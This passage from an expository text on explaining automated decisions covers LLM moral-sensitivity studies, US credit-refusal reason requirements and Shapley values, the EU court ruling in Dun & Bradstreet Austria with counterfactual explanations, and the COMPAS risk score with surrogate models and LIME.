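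Early results were discouraging. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) hid morally relevant facts among irrelevant details and found that several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, emotional but irrelevant stories before moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, almost 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the moral option. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. However, most of the models were small, and the effects were weaker in the larger GPT-4.1.

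Two later papers report more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions. The models' average similarity in meaning between the lists for the two versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. But they acknowledge that a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score.

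In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write marking schemes for moral dilemmas. The schemes from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the considerations in schemes by professional philosophers.

These optimistic results concern which considerations models can list, whereas Shaw and colleagues measured the models' choices. In Zhu and Lazar's study, Llama 3.2 3B's marking schemes covered 81% of the philosophers' considerations, yet this is the model whose choices in clear-cut cases shifted most after an unpleasant story. The comparison is rough because the studies used different dilemmas, but a model's ability to list the relevant considerations evidently doesn't guarantee that its choices depend on them.

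A competent model's choices should also change when something morally relevant does. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests this by varying an action's consequences, its emotional weight, and how close the people involved are to each other. It finds that models' choices do shift, and that researchers can control how much by adjusting the models' internal activity. A shift isn't necessarily good, because a model that favours a friend over a stranger may be responding to a duty of friendship or showing a bias that a hiring panel would want to remove.

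## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

For about fifty years, US lenders have had to tell rejected applicants which factors counted against them. These must be factors the lender actually used, even if others would have justified the refusal. Lenders that use opaque models therefore have to work out which inputs produced a refusal, and the usual method can give the same answer for two quite different decisions.

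### What a lender has to disclose

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, administers Regulation B. A lender that refuses a loan or cuts someone's credit limit has taken an "adverse action" and must give the person the specific, principal reasons in writing, or explain how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low.

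The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the regulation, requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, length of credit history and payment record, and refuses a woman because her score is too low. She also has debts high enough to justify a refusal. The lender would still break the rule by giving "debts too high" as a reason, because its system never scored her debts.

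The same rule applies when a lender uses both a score and human judgement. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons the lender gives must come from what the officer reviewed. The lender cannot cite a short credit history that lowered her score unless the officer also considered it.

The loan officer with the grudge would breach the regulation by citing the debt ratio in his letter, because the regulation requires the principal reasons for the refusal and the ratio wasn't one of them. He might claim to have complied because the commentary requires factors that the person deciding "actually reviewed", and he did look at the ratio, but looking at it didn't make it a reason for the refusal.

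The lender doesn't have to show that its reasons were good. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or why that matters. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if it's unclear how that relates to repaying a loan. This is almost the opposite of rational-basis review, in which a court accepts a good reason even if nobody acted on it.

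According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), Congress had several purposes in requiring lenders to explain refusals. Lenders who know they must give reasons should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. For example, someone whose file wrongly shows a bankruptcy needs to know that the bankruptcy counted against her. If the lender gave her a different reason, even a sound one, the error would stay in her file.

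### The rules in 2026

Circular 2022-03 was mainly about opaque models. The CFPB told lenders that they couldn't use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defence. In Circular 2023-03 (Federal Register, 2024), the CFPB warned them against just choosing the closest reason on a sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

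The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that guidance should exist only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on business. He complained that much of the withdrawn guidance went beyond the law, but didn't single out either circular. He called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

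Lenders still owe applicants the same reasons. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as policy statements that impose no legal requirements, so withdrawing them left the regulation and its commentary in place. Consumers' lawyers can also still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits, as the National Consumer Law Center explained (NCLC (2025)). Enforcement may be weaker, because Vought also announced that the CFPB would do only what statutes require. But the CFPB says in a performance report that it is checking adverse action notices as part of its work on "debanking", where banks refuse to serve customers for reasons such as politics or religion.

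In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. The changes concern discriminatory effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Neither the summary in the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) nor the one on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page mentions any change to the notices. Under another rule, from May 2026, lenders no longer have to report to the government why they refused credit to small businesses. This reporting is separate from telling applicants the reasons.

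The trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same message about opaque models as its 2022 circular. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page doesn't list the new circular, though that page mostly contains press releases and reports. The article may be describing the 2022 circular under the wrong number. Either way, a circular couldn't add to what the regulation already requires.

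### Reasons from a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor and add them up. To find the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with those of another group and lists the factors with the biggest shortfalls. Each factor has a standard phrase, called a reason code.

The commentary allows two comparison groups: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants. It also allows any method that gives substantially similar results. In this invented example, the pass mark is 135.

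| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Payment record | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 135 | 150 |

The applicant lost the most points on credit history (20) and payment record (10) when compared with people who barely passed, and on income (30) and credit history (15) when compared with all applicants. A lender that lists two reasons could therefore lawfully send her a letter with either pair, and only the second includes income. Both letters would list factors that the lender actually scored. The first would probably help her more, since it shows how she differs from people who barely got a loan.

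### Shapley values

On a scorecard, a short credit history lowers an applicant's score by the same number of points whatever her income. In a neural network, the effect of a short history may depend on income and hundreds of other inputs, so a lender can't look it up in a table of points. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had found lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs, and that some hadn't checked whether their methods for selecting reasons were accurate.

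A common solution is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised their use for explaining models in 2017.

The calculation begins with a comparison applicant, called the baseline. We replace the baseline's details with the real applicant's, one factor at a time, and record how much the model's output changes at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on what we have already replaced, we repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For a model with n factors, the credit due to factor i is:

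φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of factors that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every such set. v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in output from adding factor i to S, and the first is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i. The credits always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's.

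On a scorecard, each factor changes the total by the same amount regardless of the order in which factors are added, so its Shapley value is the gap in points between the applicant and the people who just passed. The applicant above would get −5 for income, −20 for credit history and −10 for payment record, which add up to her 35-point shortfall. Shapley values are therefore a natural extension of the method in the commentary.

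They also have an advantage over a surrogate model (a simpler model fitted to imitate the opaque one) because they come from the opaque model's own outputs. But a thousand inputs have far too many combinations to try, so software usually has to estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that explanations produced after the fact are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy.

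### Two refusals with the same explanation

An exact calculation can still hide something the applicant needs to know. Suppose two lenders look only at income and credit history. The first refuses applicants with both a low income and a short history. The second refuses anyone with either. Both refuse an applicant with a low income and a short history, and both compare that applicant with a baseline applicant they would approve, who has a good income and a long history. Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0 gives these results.

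| Details taken from the applicant | First lender (both needed) | Second lender (either enough) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low income only | 0 | 1 |
| Short history only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Low income and credit history can be added in either order. At the first lender, adding low income changes the result from 0 to 1 only if it comes second, so its credit is (0 + 1) / 2, or a half. At the second lender, low income changes the result only if it comes first, so its credit is (1 + 0) / 2, also a half. Credit history gets the other half in both cases.

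Both lenders would send the same letter, citing income and length of credit history. But if the applicant gets a better-paid job and applies again, the first lender will approve her, while the second will refuse her until her credit history is also long enough. She would have learned this from a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for her to get the loan.

Both letters are accurate, since both factors contributed to each refusal. The letters probably also comply with Regulation B, which doesn't require a lender to explain how the factors combined. But they do little to help her improve her credit, which was one of Congress's purposes.

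Shapley values are better at revealing a factor that the lender shouldn't have used. Suppose the second lender refused anyone who had either a low income or a particular national origin, even though ECOA forbids discrimination based on national origin. If an applicant with both complained, the lender could truthfully reply that it would have refused her anyway because of her income. The school board in *Mt. Healthy* won with this defence. Shapley values would still attribute half of the refusal to her national origin, provided the baseline applicant had a different one.

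### Choosing the comparison

The choice of baseline can change the explanation even more than with the scorecard. The first lender refuses only people who have both problems, so it would approve three kinds of people, any of whom could serve as the baseline.

| Baseline applicant | Credit to income | Credit to credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Good income, long history | ½ | ½ |
| Low income, long history | 0 | 1 |
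| Good income, short history | 1 | 0 |

A factor contributes nothing to the explanation when the applicant and the baseline share it, because replacing the applicant's value with the baseline's doesn't change the result. The lender could therefore keep an embarrassing factor out of its letters by choosing a baseline that shares it. If it marked people down for living in a certain district, it could compare each refused applicant with approved applicants from the same district, and the district would never appear in the letters.

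The commentary gives some protection against this. It says that a lender using a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, and it requires results similar to those from its two comparison groups. But comparing the same applicant with each group can produce different letters, and the lender doesn't have to tell her which group it used. Lenders should at least choose the group before they see who is refused and use it for every applicant.

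Software often averages over many baseline applicants, which makes the result depend less on any one of them. But mixing details from different people can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and the model's output for such an applicant may mean little.

One way to avoid this is to fill in the missing details with values that are realistic given the ones already known. This can create a worse problem for lenders, as Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi pointed out in "The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" (2020). Suppose a model uses only income, but in the lender's records income always rises and falls with the value of the applicant's car. Income can then be inferred from the car's value, so the method attributes half of income's effect to each. The lender would tell the applicant that her car counted against her although the model never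 used it, which the words "actually considered or scored" rule out.

### A reason or only a cause

A lender can correctly name the factor that led to a refusal without giving anyone's reason for it. A loan officer might treat an applicant's old car as a sign that she is short of money. If she explained that the car was a valuable classic, he would stop holding it against her, as we would expect of someone who acts on a reason, but a scorecard would still deduct the same points.

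The car's age could still be the lender's reason indirectly. If a manager put it on the scorecard because people with old cars had defaulted more often, the lender has a reason for counting it against everyone, including the owner of a classic car. This is harder to say of a network with a thousand inputs, where nobody decided how much the car's age should matter or even whether an old car should help or hurt the applicant. The manager uses the network because it predicts defaults well. The car's age is then only a cause of the refusal, but the letter would have the same wording in both cases.

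Regulation B deals with justification mostly through other rules, which apply to a lender's whole system. For example, the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* explains that a lender whose scoring system uses age as a predictive factor must show that the system is statistically sound and keep checking it. Until July 2026, Regulation B also included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by using a factor that shut out, even unintentionally, far more people of one race or sex, unless the factor met a legitimate business need.

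The April 2026 amendments removed the effects test, so lenders now have less to justify under the regulation, but they must still disclose the factors that actually led to a refusal. If SmartCredit had marked Lucie down for following French film fans and this was a principal reason for refusing her, an American bank would have to tell her so, without having to explain how it relates to repaying a mortgage.

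## A refused phone contract in Austria and the choice of which causes to cite

A US lender has to name the main factors behind a refusal, but it doesn't have to explain how it combined them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by automated means. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this phrase required, until the EU's highest court settled much of the argument in a dispute over a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

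### A refusal that didn't fit its explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit-rating firm, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

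According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm sent CK a score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. But the score showed that her credit was very good, so by the firm's own account she should have got the phone contract.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had broken the GDPR. The firm told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), her value on each factor, and the mathematical formula. To let CK check this information, the firm would also have to give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over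 the surrounding year. The court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the firm had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. The words "procedure and principles" partly reflect differences between language versions of the GDPR. The English text uses "logic", while the Czech uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The Court decided that the law covers both.

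The words "actually applied" mean that a good case for refusing CK wouldn't be enough. The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, and the Court reasoned that they can't use that right properly unless they understand the reasons that led to the decision. The challengers in the census case had a similar problem. The Court also considered the possibility that the firm had produced two results, one for CK and a worse one for the phone operator. If so, the firm would have to give CK the real result and explain why the two differed.

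The ruling ended an academic argument. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi claimed that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision, because only its non-binding preamble mentions one. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court sided with Selbst and Powles, recognizing "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and the result. It also held, as the CFPB had in the United States, that using a complicated method does not excuse a failure to explain the decision.

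The firm couldn't leave the explanation to the phone operator either. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban on purely automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise draft that had dropped this change. But a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept part of the change. Under that draft, a company could claim that it needed an automated decision for a contract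 even if a person could have made the decision instead. The company could also refuse requests for information made in bad faith, for example if someone offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

The amendments are not yet law. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that the European Parliament expected to settle its own in February. That date may slip because a split in Parliament's largest party group led to a pause in its talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

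### Too much information

The Court said the firm couldn't satisfy the GDPR just by sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Lucie had the same trouble with SmartCredit's entire design.

The expert's list has nearly the opposite weakness from the firm's letter. CK could have used it to check the firm's account, but she might have had to hire her own expert to do so.

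The Court suggested a simpler approach, in which the Austrian court could decide that it was enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it is much closer to the explanations people give each other in ordinary life.

### Why this and not that

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. In "Contrastive Explanation" (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton recalled asking his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. That explained why he had thrown the food instead of eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he hadn't left it on his plate.

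Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Under Lipton's "difference condition", explaining why the fact happened rather than the foil requires citing a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening. One of his examples is paresis, a form of paralysis that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a few of them. If Jones has paresis and Smith doesn't, Jones's syphilis explains the difference, provided that Smith never had syphilis. It doesn't explain why Jones has paresis and Doe doesn't if Doe had syphilis too. The causes of Jones's illness are the same in both cases, but the right explanation depends on whom we compare him with.

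CK might have had several foils in mind. She might have wanted to know why the operator refused her when it accepted her neighbour, or why it refused her this year when it would have accepted her last year. If she and her neighbour live in the same building, her address can't explain why the operator refused only her, even if she lost most of her points because of it. The Court's demand that the firm explain the gap between its two results is also contrastive, and the foil there is the very good score in the firm's own letter.

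Everyday explanations are also selective. People tend to cite the cause that was abnormal in the circumstances and treat the rest as background. A fire needs oxygen, but investigators don't normally cite oxygen in a report on a house fire. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that they might cite it if the fire broke out in a laboratory that was supposed to keep oxygen out.

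The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this work to AI researchers in "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence", a 2019 review of some 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and care more about causes than probabilities. He criticized researchers for relying mostly on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The same year, Mittelstadt, Wachter and the computer scientist Chris Russell argued in "Explaining Explanations in AI" that much of the field was building simplified copies of models. Experts can use these copies to work out their own explanations, but someone refused a loan would rather be given the explanation.

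Leaving out some causes doesn't make an explanation less faithful. "The seal was cracked" can be a true account of an explosion even though it omits the fuel, the oxygen and the engineer who ordered the seal. The difficulty is that many other short accounts are also true.

### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already turned the idea into a method in "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box", first circulated in 2017. Their typical explanation is that the bank refused an applicant because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

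The method looks for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but whom the model would approve. In mathematical terms, it solves:

arg min(x′) max(λ)  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant and x′ the imaginary one, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is the score needed for approval. The first part of the sum measures how far the imaginary applicant is from approval, and the second, d, measures how different the two applicants are. The search looks for the x′ that minimizes the sum. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the target, and in practice a programmer keeps raising λ until the score is close enough.

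The distance d needs some way to compare a change in income with a change in years. Wachter and colleagues recommend:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This formula divides the size of the change in each factor k by that factor's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. A €10,000 change in income therefore counts for less when incomes vary a lot. Adding up the scaled changes also favours answers that alter only one or two factors.

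Suppose a lender gives two points for every €1,000 of income, takes away two for every €1,000 of debt, and adds five for every year of credit history. It approves applicants with at least 80 points. One applicant earns €30,000, owes €15,000 and has a six-year history, so she gets 60 − 30 + 30 = 60 points and the lender refuses her.

If the typical gap in income is €10,000, raising her income to €40,000 is a change of distance 1. It brings her to exactly 80, so the total is 1 whatever the value of λ. With λ at 0.001, leaving her as she is gives a lower total, 0.001 × 20² = 0.4, so the search changes nothing. With λ at 1, leaving her as she is gives 400, so the higher income has a much lower total.

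But she could have reached 80 points in other ways. The table compares four of them for two groups of customers. In group A, the typical gaps are €10,000 for income and €4,000 for debts. In group B, they are €4,000 for income and €10,000 for debts. The typical gap in credit history is two years in both groups.

| Change that would bring her to 80 points | Distance in group A | Distance in group B |
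|---|---|---|
| Income of €40,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Debts of €5,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Credit history of 10 years | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Income of €35,000 and debts of €10,000 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

All four answers are true. A lender with group A's customers would tell her to earn more, and one with group B's would tell her to pay off debts, although both apply the same scoring rule to the same woman. The difference comes entirely from how much other people's incomes and debts vary, which is unrelated to how hard it is for her to change her own.

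This lender's rule is simple enough to print in the letter, but the method is meant for models whose rules nobody can read. It works for those models because it requires only the score the model gives each imaginary applicant, not an understanding of how the model calculates it. Anyone with access to the model can also easily test a counterfactual by entering the altered application and seeing whether the model approves it.

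### True answers that leave out what matters

Selecting which causes to cite makes a true explanation short enough to use, but whoever selects them can leave out the cause that matters. Suppose CK's score was too low for two reasons: she lived in a district with many unpaid bills, and her file contained an unpaid bill that belonged to someone else. If either had been different, she would have got the contract. The firm could truthfully write, "If you had lived in another district, the result would have been positive." CK wouldn't move house to get a phone contract, so she would probably give up, and the false record would stay in her file.

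She might spot the mistake by using her separate right to see her data, which the Court mentioned. But the letter would have given her no reason to look for it.

The letter in this example is accurate but still misleads CK. Leaving out a cause is harmless if learning about it wouldn't make the reader take back anything she had reasonably concluded. CK doesn't need to know that the firm's computers were switched on, or that her age lowered her score by a tenth of a point. But if she learned about the unpaid bill, she would stop believing that her address was the problem. So a selective account is fully faithful only if the factors it cites made the difference and the omitted ones wouldn't overturn what the reader concludes from it.

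Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations could help people both to contest a decision and to change the next one, but the best counterfactual for one purpose is often useless for the other. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know what she can change, such as her debts. Factors she can't change, such as her age, sex or place of birth, are often the ones that would give her grounds to complain. A lender could sensibly limit its letters to practical advice, but they would then leave these factors out.

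Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made this kind of objection in "The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" (2020). They also applied it to US credit letters, because both kinds of explanation select a few factors and withhold the rest. They argued that even the practical advice works only if several assumptions left out of the letter are true.

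One assumption is that a person can change one factor and leave the others alone. Imagine that the lender writes to the applicant with 60 points that it would have approved her if she had owed only €5,000. She pays off €10,000 and closes her oldest credit account, which shortens her credit history from six years to two. The lower debt adds 10 points and the shorter history removes 10, so her score is still 60. The letter was correct about an imaginary applicant who owed less and was otherwise identical, but she couldn't easily become that applicant.

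Another assumption is that the model stays the same. If the lender retrains it while she is saving up, the old advice may be worthless. It may also be wrong to assume that more is always better, because a complex model might approve an income of €40,000 and refuse one of €50,000. A letter explaining how to get approved doesn't help much if the loan comes with an interest rate she can't afford. A change that improves her score might also make the rest of her life worse, for example if she can earn more only by taking a job far from a parent she looks after.

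A lender could avoid some of these mistakes by learning more about her. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, but the lender would have to pry into her life and decide what was good for her.

A lender could promise to honour its advice for six months, even if it changed the model in the meantime. This would make the letter the kind of commitment that Peters thought machine explanations lack. The promise would not help CK, whose problem was what the letter left out.

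### Who makes the selection

Barocas and colleagues worry more broadly that companies can choose among the true answers with nobody checking. A bank might prefer the answer that helps it sell another product, or the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The formula doesn't prevent this, because the bank decides how to measure distance and which factors the search may change. A lender has the same freedom when it chooses a baseline for Shapley values.

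Wachter and colleagues' remedy is to give people several different counterfactuals. The applicant would learn far more from the four rows in the table than from any one of them. But a model with a thousand inputs could produce an enormous number of rows, and a letter listing them all would be as hard to use as the full description the Court rejected.

A better remedy is to let the applicant change details in her own application and see the result. She could then find out whether her address mattered without relying on the bank to bring it up. This fits Miller's finding that explanations are usually part of a conversation, in which people can ask again if the first answer doesn't help. But she would still have to think of the right question, and she might never ask about someone else's unpaid bill.

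Companies also have a reason to resist, because every answer reveals part of the model. A competitor could work out most of the lender's scoring rule from the first three rows of the table, since they imply that €10,000 more income counts as much as €10,000 less debt or four more years of credit history.

The Court's ruling on trade secrets also helps here. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a business secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exception. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should be able to understand how a company used their data as well as which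 data it used.

This allows for two accounts of the same decision. CK could get a short one that she can use, while an official with access to the whole method checks that it is true and leaves out nothing important. The ruling doesn't require such a check in every case, and authorities would need enough staff with the right skills to do it. But the GDPR already lets them demand any information they need for their work.

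CK couldn't have done this check herself, and she was lucky to have any sign that she needed one. The firm's explanation about equal weighting looked wrong only because it came with a very good score. With a low score, the same explanation would have fitted the refusal, whether or not it was true.

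## The COMPAS risk score and explanations by a simpler model

A Wisconsin judge cited a secret risk score, COMPAS, before sending Eric Loomis to prison. Unlike CK, Loomis did not win the right to learn how he had been scored. A common way to explain an opaque model is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Two groups of outsiders built surrogates for COMPAS and disagreed about whether the score depended on race.

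### A sentence and a secret score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. The company Northpointe designed it to help prison and probation staff plan treatment and supervision, but some judges also consult it at sentencing.

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a report prepared for the sentencing rated him high on all three COMPAS scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores weren't meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The trial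 judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation, and gave him six years in prison followed by supervision.

Loomis could see his scores and 21 questions and answers about his past, including that he had been arrested 12 times, but not how COMPAS weighted the answers, because Northpointe treats the weighting as a trade secret. His expert witness pointed out that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also argued that COMPAS counted being a man as a risk factor. The state said the program only compared him with other men, but neither side could prove its claim.

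Loomis claimed that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin court disagreed, because he could check the answers on the form, could argue that the scores were wrong, and had seen the same copy as the judge. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

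Being able to check the answers is less useful than the court suggested. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the mistake on his form but couldn't get the decision changed, because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score.

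The court also relied on the trial judge's statement, at a later hearing, that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. This resembles the defence in *Mt. Healthy*, but the main evidence was the judge's own word, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence. The requirement to name independent factors doesn't solve this problem, because judges can meet it by giving justifying reasons. A judge who would not have chosen prison without the score could still cite the seriousness of the crime.

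Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked, and "few answers were available". The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

### Two accounts of the same score

Two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS. It had obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up the influence of several factors to predict the odds of an outcome, in this case a medium or high score instead of a low one. After allowing for age, sex, past crimes, the current charge and whether the person went on to reoffend,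 black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

If we read this regression as an explanation of COMPAS, it is a surrogate model, and the explanation includes race. Rudin and colleagues objected that a surrogate can use race even if COMPAS doesn't. Young people get higher scores, and black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger. If the surrogate gets the effect of age slightly wrong, including race can compensate for the error.

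Northpointe's documentation implies that a defendant's score falls by the same amount with each year of age. To test this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. These scores formed a curve instead of a straight line. The raw score fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, 0.032 per year between 33 and 50, and 0.021 per year after that. The researchers then subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

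ProPublica's published regression sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so Rudin and colleagues aren't quite fair when they accuse it of assuming a straight line for age. But the bands have a similar weakness, because the regression ignores age differences within each one. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the score falls by about 0.8 between 25 and 45, nearly half of its total fall between 18 and 70. If the black defendants in that band were younger than the white ones, the regression would attribute some of the effect of their youth to race.

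The rival account is also uncertain. Rudin and colleagues had no data on defendants' answers about work, education or drug use, such as how hard they find it to get a job above the minimum wage. They expected these answers to be correlated with race, so race adding so little is some evidence that the answers don't have a large effect on the score. But Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only Northpointe could confirm this.

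One of ProPublica's findings doesn't depend on a surrogate model. Among defendants who didn't reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age would look just as unfair by this measure. People can dispute whether the scores are justified in this way without knowing how COMPAS produces them.

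### Fitting a line near one point

ProPublica's regression covers a whole county, but a defendant or borrower usually wants an explanation of one decision. A popular program for this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs.

LIME makes many altered copies of the person's data and runs each through the opaque model. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. Then it fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few factors, and presents those weights as the explanation. Formally, it looks for:

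ξ(x) = arg min(g ∈ G)  L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the person, f is the opaque model, and g is a candidate from G, a family of simple models. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is a simplified description of z, such as a list of the words a document contains. L is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each weighted by πₓ. This weight shrinks as the distance D from x grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω penalizes complexity and can rule out any explanation with more than, say, ten factors.

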